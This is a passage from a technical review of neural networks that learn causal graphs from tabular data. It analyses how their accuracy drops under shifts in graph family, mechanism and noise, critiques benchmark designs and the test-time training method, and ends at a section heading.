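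Deng and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice, once with AVICI and once with a network called SiCL. Zhang, Huang and colleagues designed SiCL in *Learning Identifiable Structures Helps Avoid Bias in DNN-based Supervised Causal Learning* (2025) to fix a flaw in networks that, like AVICI, predict each arrow independently. When a table fits the linear Gaussian chain $X \to T \to Y$ and its reversal equally well, a graph sampled from AVICI's probabilities is the collider $X \to T \leftarrow Y$ a quarter of the time, even if those probabilities are ideal and although the collider is inconsistent with the data. SiCL instead predicts the *skeleton* (which pairs of variables are connected, regardless of direction) and then the colliders. Together, the skeleton and colliders determine the Markov equivalence class.

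With AVICI, every kind of shift lowered the score, and mechanism shifts did particular damage. For SiCL, Deng and colleagues scored only the skeleton. These are the AUROCs for connected pairs, multiplied by 100 (ER stands for Erdős–Rényi and SF for scale-free):

| Training data | Fourier ER | Fourier SF | Linear ER | Linear SF | Chebyshev ER | Chebyshev SF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
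| Matched | 82.1 | 100.0 | 81.4 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| Graph shift | 66.4 | 85.4 | 65.8 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 92.9 | 79.6 |
| Noise shift | 60.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 79.8 |
| Mechanism shift | 62.1 | 66.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 67.7 |
| Mixed | 64.4 | 74.4 | 66.7 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 |

All five networks in a column are tested on the same kind of table, so the matched score already reflects how hard that kind is. On Fourier/Erdős–Rényi tables, for example, the network trained on Chebyshev data scores 20 points below the matched one, and harder test data can't explain the gap. Comparisons along a row don't control for difficulty, since even the matched scores range from 81 to 100.

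### Which shift does the most harm?

The mechanism shift lowers the score by 25 points on average, about twice as much as either of the other shifts, but the ranking varies by column. For Fourier mechanisms on Erdős–Rényi graphs, the noise shift gives the lowest score, 60.0 against 62.1 for the mechanism shift. For Chebyshev mechanisms on the same graphs, the graph shift gives the lowest, 73.0 against 76.1. Both gaps are small compared with the standard deviations in these cells, which are between 5.7 and 8.9 points, so the two reversals could be due to chance. The columns differ much more clearly in the effect of an unfamiliar noise distribution, which lowers the score by 22 points on Fourier/Erdős–Rényi tables and by only 6 on Chebyshev/Erdős–Rényi ones.

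The large average for the mechanism shift comes mostly from two columns. On the three kinds of Erdős–Rényi table, the average losses are 20 points for mechanism, 18 for graph and 15 for noise, differences too small to support much of a ranking. On scale-free tables they are 30, 9 and 12. The 30 comes largely from exchanging Fourier and Chebyshev mechanisms, which lowers the score by 34 points in one direction and 42 in the other. Part of the contrast is a floor effect, since a matched score of 82 is only 32 points above chance, while a matched score of 100 is 50 points above it.

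The perfect scores on scale-free tables, with a standard deviation of zero, are odd because one would expect occasional mistakes with only 200 rows. Perhaps scale-free skeletons with ten variables are so regular that a network can infer the rest once it has found the hubs. This would fit the asymmetry of the graph shift. Networks trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs lose 15, 6 and 7 points on scale-free tables, while networks trained on scale-free graphs lose 16, 16 and 21 on Erdős–Rényi ones. The Erdős–Rényi procedure can produce any graph, including one with hubs, so a network trained on it would be less likely to rely on a particular pattern.

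Even with the test tables fixed, some training sets may produce weaker networks than others. For two of the shifts, averaging over a pair of columns cancels any constant difference between training sets, as in the AVICI experiment that exchanged linear and Fourier tables. In the graph shift, the Erdős–Rényi and scale-free training sets exchange roles between columns, and the average loss is 15.2 points for Fourier mechanisms, 10.8 for linear and 14.2 for Chebyshev. In the mechanism shift, the Fourier and Chebyshev training sets exchange roles in the same way, and the average loss is 19.1 points on Erdős–Rényi graphs and 37.6 on scale-free ones. The mechanism shift is therefore still the more harmful of the two after this correction. The noise shifts can't be corrected this way because no network trained on, for example, Fourier mechanisms with uniform noise was tested on the same kind of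 tables.

The small training sets limit how far these losses generalise to other predictors. Zhang and colleagues trained SiCL on 1.8 million newly generated tables (120,000 batches of 15), compared with 2,000 here, and found that its skeletons kept improving with more training graphs. The Chebyshev mechanisms come from *Graph Structure Inference with BAM* (Froehlich and Koeppl, 2024). Froehlich and Koeppl chose these polynomials because a few terms approximate most well-behaved functions. They trained on a constant supply of new tables with 10 to 100 variables and noise from mixtures of Gaussians, and reported that their network generalised to linear and several other nonlinear relationships. Deng and colleagues' Chebyshev networks, by contrast, lost 20 and 34 points on Fourier tables. Both studies trained on Chebyshev functions, so the difference may well lie in the number and variety of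 the tables, though the studies also used different networks and scores.

### A joint shift in an older table

Deng and colleagues report no joint shift, so their results can't show whether the losses from different shifts add up. The SiCL paper from the year before fills part of this gap. To test one part of their network, Zhang and colleagues trained it on four kinds of data, linear or Fourier mechanisms on Erdős–Rényi or scale-free graphs, and tested each version on all four. The noise was Gaussian throughout. They did not present this as a study of interactions, but it contains everything needed to compute them. These are the skeleton AUROCs, again with the test data fixed in each row:

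| Test tables | Matched | Graph shift | Mechanism shift | Both | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ER | 89.6 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 74.5 | +3.5 |
| Linear SF | 97.9 | 96.0 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 92.3 | −4.3 |
| Fourier ER | 85.7 | 80.5 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 61.8 | +4.4 |
| Fourier SF | 94.2 | 87.0 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 72.4 | −1.0 |

The interactions average +0.7, so the losses from the graph and the mechanism are roughly additive in this experiment. Shifting both together does slightly less harm than the sum of the separate losses on Erdős–Rényi tables, and slightly more on scale-free tables. Zhang and colleagues report no standard errors for these scores, so differences of four points could be noise. However, the interactions for a simpler version of SiCL in the same table have the same signs in the same order (+5.2, −7.3, +4.7 and −1.8).

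The positive interactions may be partly a floor effect. A network can score well above 50 on skeletons just by ranking pairs by how strongly they correlate. Once a mechanism shift has reduced the network to something like that, a wrong graph family can't lower its score much further. On Fourier/Erdős–Rényi tables, the mechanism shift alone brings the score down to 67.0, and adding the graph shift lowers it by less than another point.

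The direction of a mechanism shift matters here too. Networks trained on linear data lose 19 and 15 points on Fourier tables, whereas those trained on Fourier data lose only 8 and 4 on linear tables. Of the two families, only Fourier includes both curved and nearly straight functions. Deng and colleagues tested only the milder shift, from Fourier to linear.

### Do the networks memorise combinations?

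The bottom row of the first results table gives the recombination test, where the mixed networks score 77.5 on average, 15.5 below the matched ones. Deng and colleagues conclude that such networks memorise specific combinations of graph, mechanism and noise rather than learning what each component contributes. They consider this a more fundamental failure than the fragility under single shifts, because it means no fixed training set could be broad enough.

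"Memorise" overstates these results. A network that had only memorised its training combinations should perform at chance on any other, but the mixed networks keep 27.5 of the 43 points by which the matched ones exceed chance. They keep about four fifths of that margin on Chebyshev tables and a little less than half on Fourier tables. Some of this could again come from ranking pairs by their correlation, and a baseline that only ranked pairs this way would have shown how much.

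The composition of the mixture raises further doubts. It contains six kinds of table in equal parts:

| Mechanism | Noise in the mixed training set | Noise in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier (ER and SF) | uniform | Gaussian |
| Linear (ER and SF) | Gaussian | uniform |
| Chebyshev (ER and SF) | uniform | Gaussian |

Every mechanism and every kind of noise appears with both graph families in training. Only the pairings of mechanism with noise are new in the test, so the result is not evidence about new combinations that involve graph families.

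For Fourier and Chebyshev mechanisms, this makes the recombination test nearly the same as the noise shift. In both, the network is trained on the mechanism only with uniform noise and then tested on it with Gaussian noise. The mixture only replaces most of those training tables with others. In these four columns the noise-shift networks average 82.4 and the mixed ones 78.9, and most of that difference comes from Fourier/scale-free tables, where the scores are 91.7 and 74.4. The "more fundamental" failure is therefore largely the ordinary noise shift measured again. The comparison does give Deng and colleagues' conclusion some support, because the mixed networks were also trained on linear tables with Gaussian noise and evidently gained little from it.

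They may instead have gained something but lost it because they had fewer training tables for each combination. Splitting 2,000 tables among six combinations leaves about 330 for each, one sixth of what a matched or noise-shift network gets. Montagna and colleagues cut their mixed training set to a third without much harm, but that still left 5,000 tables, and their network only had to orient a single arrow.

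Another problem affects AVICI more than SiCL. A third of the mixture consists of linear tables with Gaussian noise, in which the direction of many arrows is not identifiable. AVICI therefore gets no example of how to orient such arrows in linear data before it is tested on linear tables with uniform noise, so a failure on those tables is weak evidence about recombination. SiCL's skeleton scores are less affected, because the connected pairs can still be identified from linear Gaussian tables.

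A few more training sets would separate these explanations. For Fourier tables with Gaussian noise as the test, they could be:

| Additional training set | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| 330 matched tables and nothing else | A score as low as the mixed network's would mean that the shortage of tables explains the loss |
| The mixture with 2,000 tables of each kind | A score near the matched one would also point to the shortage |
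| The mixture plus 330 tables of the test combination | A large gain would mean that the novelty of the combination matters |
| The mixture with Gaussian noise moved from linear to Chebyshev tables | A gain for AVICI but not for SiCL would point to the unidentifiable arrows |

Even with all of these, the mixture would be a harsh test, because each mechanism comes with only one kind of noise, so the network cannot learn which features of a table come from the mechanism and which from the noise. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied this problem with image classifiers that had to name two attributes of an object, such as its colour and its shape. They varied the number of images separately from the number of combinations. More images of the same combinations did not improve performance on unseen ones, but more attribute values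 and more combinations did. They also proved that if a network represents an object as the sum of one vector for each attribute, two combinations per value are enough to generalise perfectly to all the others, whereas each mechanism in the causal mixture appears in only one combination.

A fairer recombination test would use at least three kinds of noise, show each mechanism with two of them, and keep the third for the test. Evidence from robotics suggests that the choice of combinations also matters. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), small training sets that covered every component still led to poor results on new combinations. Training on a quarter of the 64 possible tasks, chosen to cover every *pair* of components, gave a success rate of 78.2 percent on unseen tasks, compared with 78.6 percent overall after training on all 64. Neither study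 involves causal graphs, but both are reasons not to infer from one sparse mixture that networks can't recombine what they have learned.

### Making a training set for each table

Deng and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from these failures. If no fixed training set is broad enough, one can generate a new one for every table and make it resemble that table as closely as possible. Their method, *test-time training*, has four steps:

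1. Start from a rough guess at the graph, either a random one or the output of NOTEARS.
2. Change the graph step by step, 2,000 times. Each step proposes to add, delete or reverse one arrow without creating a cycle, and a score decides how likely the change is to be accepted. The last 200 graphs of the search are kept.
3. For each of these 200 graphs, fit a function for every variable to the test table, using the parents in that graph. The leftover errors serve as the noise. Then simulate a new table from the fitted model.
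4. Train AVICI on the 200 pairs of simulated table and graph, and apply it to the test table.

The score of a graph *G* for a table *D* rewards a good fit and charges one point for every arrow:

$$\text{score}(G, D) = \text{AD}(G, D) - (\text{number of arrows in } G)$$

AD stands for "alignment of distribution" and measures how probable the data are under the fitted functions and noise. Without the penalty for arrows, the search tends towards dense graphs, because adding arrows never worsens the fit, and the final AUROC on Chebyshev tables falls from 83.0 to 69.7.

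The printed formulas would cause problems for anyone who implemented them literally. The paper defines AD as an average over rows and variables. On that scale, one more arrow could hardly ever improve the fit by a whole point, so the best graph would usually be empty. The AD values in the results, between −218 and −370, suggest a sum over the 200 rows. The rule for accepting a change has a more serious problem, because the probability is the new score divided by the old one, capped at 1, and the scores are negative. A change from −400 to −420 makes the graph worse but gives a ratio of 1.05, so it would always be accepted, while an improvement from −400 to −380 would be accepted only 95 percent of the time. The search did find better graphs than it started from on two of the three kinds of synthetic table, so the program Deng and colleagues ran probably used a different rule.

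ML4S, a 2022 method, used an earlier form of this idea. It trains on graphs similar to a first guess at the test graph, but only to predict skeletons. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) applies the idea to data with interventions.

### What the retraining adds

These are the AUROCs for arrows on synthetic tables, averaged over the two graph families:

| Method | Fourier | Linear | Chebyshev |
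|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 61.1 | 60.9 | 59.8 |
| NOTEARS | 80.5 | 82.0 | 52.2 |
| NoGAM | 87.6 | 79.2 | 72.3 |
| AVICI, public checkpoint | 97.8 | 75.6 | 81.7 |
| Test-time training, random start | 88.4 | 82.3 | 79.6 |
| Test-time training, NOTEARS start | 91.8 | 86.3 | 83.0 |

Test-time training scored highest on linear and Chebyshev tables and second on Fourier tables, a kind of data the public AVICI checkpoint had trained on. Its lead on Chebyshev tables is only 1.3 points, with standard deviations of about 9 and 11, so the result is effectively a tie. The method also beat the checkpoint on data that Deng and colleagues simulated with Chebyshev mechanisms for four published networks, including Asia and Cancer. They also report gains on gene and protein data.

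Other scores are less favourable. On linear tables, the search starts from the NOTEARS graph and lowers the F1 from 76.6 to 65.4 and the AUPRC from 69.7 to 65.0, so a user who wanted a definite graph would have done better to keep the NOTEARS graph unchanged.

Deng and colleagues compare the network's output with the highest-scoring graph from the search to show that the network improves on the search alone. On Fourier tables, the AUROC rises from 80.5 for the starting graph to 88.9 for the best graph and 91.8 for the network. On Chebyshev tables, it rises from 52.2 to 75.8 to 83.0. On linear tables, the search lowers it slightly, from 82.0 to 80.1, and the network then raises it to 86.3.

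This comparison favours the network because AUROC measures how well the possible arrows are ranked, and a single graph can only mark each one as present or absent. A much simpler way to get a ranking from the search is to count how many of the 200 graphs contain each arrow. Lorch and colleagues obtained probabilities for the older methods by a similar count over graphs from resampled tables. Deng and colleagues do not report this baseline, so some or even all of the last improvement might come from averaging over the graphs. The network could easily learn to do little more than this averaging, because consecutive graphs in the search differ by at most one arrow and the 200 training graphs are therefore much alike. AVICI ignores the order of the columns, but the network could still recognise each column by its distribution, since the simulated columns resemble the real ones.

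Test-time training is slow. For a table with 10 variables, the search takes 26 minutes, the simulation 1.3 and the training 3.3. With 30 variables, the total is just over two hours, nearly all of it for the search. A trained AVICI model needs seconds, although training each one took Lorch and colleagues about four days on eight processors, or 768 processor-hours. By this rough comparison, test-time training uses less computing time overall for fewer than about 360 tables of 30 variables. Deng and colleagues argue that a scientist studying protein interactions will gladly wait hours or even weeks for a more reliable answer, which is reasonable if the method does provide one.

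### Shift tests for a method that always retrains

A shift test compares test data with a fixed training distribution. Test-time training has no such distribution, because changing the graph family or the noise in the test tables also changes the training data. One can still compare the method's scores on linear and Chebyshev tables, but this is more like comparing scores for NoGAM or LiNGAM, which tests how well a method's assumptions fit the data.

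The function-fitting step in test-time training makes two assumptions. Deng and colleagues use generalised additive models, which add up one smooth curve for each parent, and then add noise that doesn't depend on the parents. Fourier mechanisms with several parents violate the first assumption, because the effect of one parent can depend on the value of another, but the method still handles them well. None of the synthetic tests violates the second assumption, for example with noise whose spread depends on the causes or with post-nonlinear mechanisms. Those shifts would be the informative ones for this method, because retraining can't correct a mismatch that the fitting step builds into every simulated table.

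Researchers could also create a mismatch inside the method on purpose, for example by fitting only straight lines or replacing the residuals with Gaussian noise. Deng and colleagues did something like this for the graph. Using Fourier tables on Erdős–Rényi graphs, they skipped the search and trained on graphs made by adding arrows to the true one. With about 26 arrows in the training graphs, the network recovered the true graph perfectly, which is unsurprising because those graphs were all close to it. The AUROC was 97.2 with 32 arrows and 90.8 with 37. The fit to the test table improved slightly, by 3.4 percent from the sparsest graphs to the densest, so choosing a training set by fit alone would have selected the one that gave the worst predictions.

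## Shift tests of models trained on broad simulated data, 2024 to 2026

Deng and colleagues concluded that no fixed training set could be broad enough for a learned predictor. Other researchers who built predictors in 2026 widened the training set instead, in one case to 32 million tables. Broader training data makes shift tests harder to design, because the generator covers more families and fewer natural ones are left for the test.

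### CauScale: unseen functions

*CauScale* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a predictor that can handle 1,000 variables. Like AVICI, it alternates attention between rows and columns, but it averages groups of rows between layers to save time and memory. Its second input is the table's inverse covariance matrix, which for linear data is a rough guide to which variables are connected.

The training graphs are Erdős–Rényi or scale-free, with 10 to 500 variables and one to four arrows per variable. Mechanisms are linear or small neural networks with random weights, and the noise is Gaussian. Each table has 1,000 rows. In tables with 100 variables, about 99 percent of the rows come from single-variable interventions. Each shift test replaces one component with a new family: block-model graphs, uniform or Laplace noise, or sigmoid or polynomial mechanisms.

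The graph and noise results appear only in a plot, without printed values. From it, Peng and colleagues conclude that CauScale generalises well to new graphs and is more sensitive to new noise and new functions. For the functions they also print scores. These are AUPRC values, multiplied by 100, on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 100 variables and 400 arrows, where random guessing would score about 4:

| Method | Linear (in training) | Sigmoid (unseen) | Polynomial (unseen) |
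|---|---|---|---|
| CauScale | 99.6 | 84.4 | 50.3 |
| SEA | 92.1 | 72.7 | 36.2 |
| SDCD | 42.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Correlation | 20.1 | 28.4 | 23.1 |

SEA is a pretrained network that combines graphs estimated by classical algorithms on subsets of the variables. SDCD fits a model to each table separately, and the bottom row shows the results of ranking pairs of variables by plain correlation. The paper's abstract reports 84.4 for out-of-distribution data, which is the sigmoid score alone.

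SEA is the most useful comparison for CauScale because their training data came from the same generator, so both networks are tested under the same shift. SEA loses 19 points on sigmoids and 56 on polynomials, while CauScale loses 15 and 49. Since two quite different architectures lose similar amounts, the main cause is probably the training data or the difficulty of the tables. SDCD scores almost the same on polynomial tables as on linear ones, so polynomials are not harder for every method.

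The sigmoid may add little that is new in functional form, because root variables and intervened variables in this generator lie between −1 and 1, where the sigmoid differs from the straight line $0.5 + x/4$ by less than 0.02. However, its shallow slope weakens a parent's influence. With a weight of 1 and average noise, a linear parent explains 58 percent of its effect's variance, while a sigmoid parent explains only 7 percent. If the weights are similar in both sets of tables, part of CauScale's loss on sigmoids comes from these weaker causal links. SDCD's higher score on sigmoids is evidence against this explanation.

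Polynomial mechanisms are further from the training data and make CauScale's second input less useful. Each is the sum of a constant, a multiple of the parent and a multiple of the parent's square. For a parent spread evenly between −1 and 1, the square has no covariance with the parent, so the covariance matrix doesn't capture that part of the effect. When Peng and colleagues ranked pairs using the inverse covariance matrix alone, AUROC fell from 93.6 on linear tables to 72.7 on polynomial ones.

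On polynomial data, CauScale's accuracy falls mostly because it fails to find connected pairs. A predictor that found every connected pair but could not distinguish their directions would have an AUROC of about 98 on these graphs. CauScale's is 79.4, hardly better than the 76.9 of plain correlation. Yet it gives the correct direction a higher probability than the reverse for 82 percent of the true arrows. The interventions probably help here, as they did in Ke and colleagues' tests. Without them the share falls to 72 percent, though tables without interventions also differ from those CauScale was trained on.

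### Larger graphs and new functions together

Peng and colleagues run no joint shift of graph family, mechanism and noise, but they do combine new functions with graphs twice as large as any in training. The results without interventions are complete enough to compute the interactions. These are again AUPRC values:

| Mechanism | 100 variables | 1,000 variables | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (in training) | 98.3 | 97.7 | −0.6 |
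| Neural network (in training) | 86.0 | 71.8 | −14.2 |
| Sigmoid (unseen) | 76.4 | 63.1 | −13.3 |
| Polynomial (unseen) | 45.3 | 28.7 | −16.6 |

CauScale was trained on neural networks but not on sigmoids or polynomials. Measured against linear tables, the interaction between graph size and mechanism is −13.6 for neural networks, −12.7 for sigmoids and −16.0 for polynomials. Most of the interaction therefore comes from nonlinear tables getting harder as the graph grows, rather than from unseen functions making an unfamiliar size more harmful. The larger graphs also have half as many arrows per variable, which lowers the chance level from 4 to 0.2.

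With interventions, CauScale makes an average of 3,985 errors on polynomial graphs of 1,000 variables, about twice the number for an empty graph. The standard deviation over the five test graphs is 2,975, so one or two graphs with very many errors could easily account for the high average. SDCD makes the fewest errors on these graphs, 1,798.

CauScale's good result on block-model graphs depends on how strongly the blocks differ from the rest of the graph. A block model is an Erdős–Rényi graph if edges within and between blocks are equally likely, so one family can be changed gradually into the other, which is not true of most pairs of graph families. Lowering the share of edges between blocks in steps would show how far CauScale's robustness to new graphs extends.

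### DAG-FM: how unseen are the unseen settings?

In DAG-FM, one network finds a *leaf*, a variable that causes no other, and a second network finds the leaf's parents. DAG-FM then removes the leaf and repeats, so the graph it builds can't contain a cycle. Inside the leaf network, a router passes each case to one of several *experts*, parts of the network that each specialise in one kind of mechanism.

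The training generator is much broader than CauScale's. It draws Erdős–Rényi, scale-free and Watts–Strogatz graphs with 2 to 100 variables, and noise from ten families. Functions can be linear, neural networks, sums of sine waves, random Fourier features or random forests. They are used in five types of mechanism: linear with non-Gaussian noise, nonlinear with additive noise, heteroscedastic, post-nonlinear, and a general type in which the noise is another input to the function. The generator picks a type for each variable separately, so a single table can mix all five. The network trains on 32 million tables, in 500,000 steps of 64 tables each.

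*DAG-FM* reports four out-of-distribution tests:

- *Graph:* block-model graphs.
- *Noise:* half-normal and Weibull distributions.
- *Mechanism:* heteroscedastic mechanisms with an invertible function applied afterwards, $x_j = h\big(a(x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}) + b(x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})\,\varepsilon_j\big)$.
- *Mixture:* tables in which some variables have this new mechanism and others have familiar ones.

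In all four settings, DAG-FM scores higher than AVICI, CauScale, FoundCause and TabCausal, another network pretrained on simulated tables. The paper plots these scores but does not give the numerical values. The settings show how hard it is to find something new to test after such broad training.

The noise test is the clearest case, because good performance on it is very weak evidence about unfamiliar noise. Its Weibull distribution has a shape parameter of 1, which makes it an exponential distribution, one of the ten training families. The generator also rescales all noise, which removes any difference in scale. The half-normal distribution is new, but its shape is close to that of a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4, which is within the training range. The half-normal has a skewness of 1.00 and an excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 0.87, compared with 1.05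 and 0.70 for the beta.

The training data also contains mechanisms similar to the new one. After simulating a table, the generator distorts a quarter of the columns on average, using the same invertible functions used as $h$ in the test. About a fifth of the variables with parents have a heteroscedastic mechanism, so about one in twenty has both that and the distortion. If such a variable is a leaf, its column has exactly the form of the "unseen" mechanism. For other variables the match is imperfect, because the generator computes their children from the undistorted values. This overlap matters because DAG-FM works by finding leaves.

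Only the block-model graphs are straightforwardly absent from training. The mixture test applies the mechanism shift to only some of the variables, so it may well be milder than a shift applied to all of them, and it doesn't shift several components jointly.

Another experiment in the paper gradually changes the mix of five mechanism types, all seen in training. The training data contained them in equal shares. In the test tables, the probability of one type rises from 0 to 1, and the other four split the remainder equally. DAG-FM stays ahead of the other pretrained networks for the four types whose direction is identifiable under the paper's conditions. For the general type, which has no such guarantee, scores fall noticeably once its share exceeds one half. This decline could reflect a limit on what can be inferred from the data as easily as a failure to generalise.

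### CDFM and FoundCause: little left outside

CDFM's simulated training data are even more varied. Qiao and colleagues use Erdős–Rényi, scale-free, Watts–Strogatz, block-model and geometric graphs, as well as scale-free graphs with the arrows reversed. The mechanisms include linear, Fourier, post-nonlinear and physics-inspired functions, and probability tables for categorical variables. The noise families range from Gaussian to Cauchy. Some of the simulated datasets have measurement errors, rounded values, missing entries or hidden common causes. The training data include every graph family and noise family that Lorch and colleagues reserved for their shifted tests, so AVICI's 2022 shift test would be mostly in-distribution for CDFM.

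The main evaluation of CDFM uses 15 mechanism families with new random seeds. This checks that the network has not memorised individual tables, but nearly all the families have counterparts in the training generator. The exception seems to be the time-lagged mechanism, which is missing from the paper's description of the training data. CDFM's AUROC is 0.854 on this mechanism but only 0.767, the lowest of the 15, on categorical tables, which are in the training data. The families evidently differ enough in difficulty to hide an effect of novelty.

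*FoundCause* also trains on a wide range of synthetic graphs and mechanisms, with 2 to 50 variables and 100 to 599 rows. The network receives 45 precomputed statistics for each pair of variables, such as correlations and measures of asymmetry between the two directions. A separate output predicts which pairs share a hidden cause. The main test applies the network to 14 datasets from other sources rather than changing one part of the simulator. Eight are simulated from known or published graphs and six are measured.

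For hidden causes, the paper also reports scores on FoundCause's own generator, so the change of data source becomes a shift test. It includes FCI, an extension of PC that allows for hidden causes and needs no training. These are F1 scores for finding the pairs that share a hidden cause:

| Test data | FoundCause | CDFM | FCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause's training generator | 0.299 | 0.111 | 0.197 |
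| Five simulated networks with hubs hidden | 0.152 | 0.126 | 0.202 |
| 14 datasets with random variables hidden | 0.087 | 0.052 | 0.064 |

FoundCause's score halves when the test moves from the generator to the five networks, while FCI and CDFM do slightly better. Harder data are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the drop looks like a failure to generalise. All three methods then lose at least 40 percent of their score on the 14 datasets, which suggests that the task itself is harder there.

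A related experiment retrains FoundCause without its 45 precomputed statistics. The average F1 for arrows on the 14 datasets falls from 0.531 to 0.169. The paper reports no score for the reduced network on its own training generator, so the network may have failed to learn the task. The drop therefore does not establish that precomputed statistics transfer to new data better than learned features do. AVICI, which also lacks these statistics, scores 0.407 on the same datasets.

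### Who chooses the test?

Almost any other family makes a reasonable test of a model trained on narrow data, but researchers who train on broad data have to search for something they left out, and they already know the generator and the network's strengths. The test they choose may be close to the training data, like DAG-FM's Weibull noise, or it may be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to novelty. For example, SEA scores 72.7 on CauScale's sigmoid tables, which are new to it, but only 51.2 on neural-network tables with non-additive noise, a kind it trained on.

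A model's training generator is foreign territory for its competitors, so the papers can be read together as a set of unplanned shift tests. These are F1 scores from three of them:

| Method | DAG-FM's mixed tables | CDFM's 15 families, 1,000 rows | FoundCause's 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-FM | 0.67 | – | – |
| CDFM | – | 0.578 | 0.469 |
| FoundCause | 0.57 | – | 0.531 |
| TabCausal | 0.54 | 0.396 | 0.495 |
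| CauScale | 0.41 | – | 0.365 |
| AVICI | 0.37 | 0.360 | 0.407 |
| GES | 0.48 | 0.383 | 0.505 |
| PC | 0.34 | 0.493 | 0.451 |

Each new model ranks first in the paper that introduced it. CDFM leads TabCausal by 0.18 on its own families but trails it by 0.03 on the 14 datasets. FoundCause's lead is better evidence of generalisation, because its test data did not come from its training generator. However, *FoundCause* averages the model's predictions over ten passes with shuffled columns and does not do this for the competing models.

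The ranking of the classical methods also changes, with PC well ahead of GES on CDFM's families and behind it in the other two columns. Scoring rules account for some of this. When PC leaves an edge undirected, *DAG-FM* orients it by the order of the data columns, while *FoundCause* counts it as an arrow in each direction.

Some entries in these comparisons need checking before they are used as controls. On the linear tables in *DAG-FM*, DirectLiNGAM has the best causal order of any method, with only 2 percent of arrows contradicting it, but an F1 of 0.01. Reading its output matrix with rows and columns exchanged would explain both numbers. The ranges printed beside the F1 scores are also too wide to be 95 percent confidence intervals, as they are labeled. They are mostly 0.15 to 0.20, while an interval for the mean of 100 scores between 0 and 1 can't extend much more than 0.1 to either side.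 They are probably standard deviations, which would make DAG-FM's lead of 0.10 over FoundCause clearly larger than chance would produce.

One remedy is to have someone other than a model's developers choose the test. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,200 causal models: 1,000 are synthetic, 100 describe everyday operational processes and 100 use scientific formulas. Method rankings changed substantially between the three groups and again on real data, and no method was best everywhere. The team also developed TabCausal, so they aren't neutral.

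Li and colleagues also point out that any public benchmark can become training data for later networks. They have released only half of the benchmark's models and will publish the rest gradually. This protects against training on the exact test cases, but a network may still have trained on the same families. A high score can then reflect this overlap, which the benchmark does not measure.

Researchers could also choose the unseen setting at random before training, so that nobody could pick an easy one. For DAG-FM, they might draw one of the ten noise families, train a network without it, and test that network on it. Testing the network trained on all ten would show how much better a network does when it has seen the family, a comparison that most shift tests lack. The omitted family could still resemble one used in training, as exponential noise resembles gamma noise, so researchers would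 have to leave out related families together. Leaving out each graph family, mechanism type and noise family in turn would take 18 further training runs, which is a lot of computation for a network that needs 32 million tables.

### Predicting functions and choosing experiments

The same kind of test works for networks that output something other than a graph. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* introduces Cond-FiP, a network that takes a table and its graph and predicts the mechanisms. It can then simulate the effects of interventions. The score is the error in the predicted values instead of the number of wrong arrows.

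Providing the graph removes the main difficulty in interpreting the earlier tests. If the noise is additive and has mean zero, the mechanism is the average value of the effect given its parents:

$$f_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[x_j \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)} = x\big]$$

The data determine this function for parent values that occur in the data, even when the mechanisms are linear and the noise is Gaussian. A poor score can therefore come from too few rows, or from an intervention that sets a variable to a value that never occurs in the data, but not from an unidentifiable causal direction.

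Errors can also grow along the graph. In the hand-made chain with $x_2 = 2x_1 + \varepsilon_2$ and $x_3 = x_2^2 + \varepsilon_3$, suppose a network predicts a slope of 1.8 instead of 2 but predicts the second mechanism exactly. After an intervention that sets $x_1$ to 1, the predicted mean of $x_2$ is 1.8 instead of 2.0, an error of 0.2, and the predicted mean of $x_3$ is 4.24 instead of 5, an error of 0.76. A shift to a graph family with longer chains could thus raise the interventional error even if every function were predicted as accurately as before.

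Cond-FiP performed about as well as methods fitted to each table separately, both on familiar data and on shifted data from AVICI's benchmark. The similar performance on shifted data suggests that the shift did Cond-FiP little harm. As with AVICI, though, the shifted setting changes several components at once.

Annadani and colleagues developed CAASL, a network that chooses the next intervention. They count a test as out-of-distribution if the distribution of graphs, mechanisms or noise differs from the one used in training. The label covers both a slightly different noise variance and an entirely new graph family, so it does not show how demanding a test is.

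A strategy for choosing experiments also affects the data it receives next. If an unfamiliar mechanism leads CAASL to a poor first choice, its next choice is based on a table that would have been rare in training, and the mismatch can grow. A predictor that reads one finished table doesn't have this problem. The growing mismatch may partly explain why CAASL's lead over random choice became so small under heteroscedastic noise.

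### What each study changed

None of these six studies tests all eight combinations of shifted and unshifted graph, mechanism and noise, so none can measure how the three shifts interact. When they shift more than one factor, they either add the changes one at a time or replace the whole data source.

| Study | What changed | Parameters or family | Joint shift | Which factor hurt most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
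| Peng and colleagues (CauScale) | Graph, noise, mechanism, graph size | Families, except for size | Only size with mechanism | Mechanism and noise more than graph; polynomials worst among the printed scores |
| *DAG-FM* | Graph, noise, mechanism, mixture of mechanisms | Families, but one "new" noise family was in training | No | Plotted without values |
| Qiao and colleagues (CDFM) | Random seeds, within 15 mechanism families | Neither, apart from time-lagged mechanisms | No | Not tested; categorical tables had the lowest AUROC |
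| *FoundCause* | The whole data source | Both, without control | Yes | Not separable |
| Cond-FiP | Graph, mechanism and noise, from AVICI's benchmark | Families for graph and noise, parameters for mechanisms | Yes | Not separable in the joint setting |
| Annadani and colleagues (CAASL) | Graph, then mechanism, then noise; heteroscedastic noise alone | Families for graph and noise | Yes, in sequence | Not separable in the sequence; heteroscedastic noise alone left little lead over random choice |

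## When simulated data give away the answer through variance

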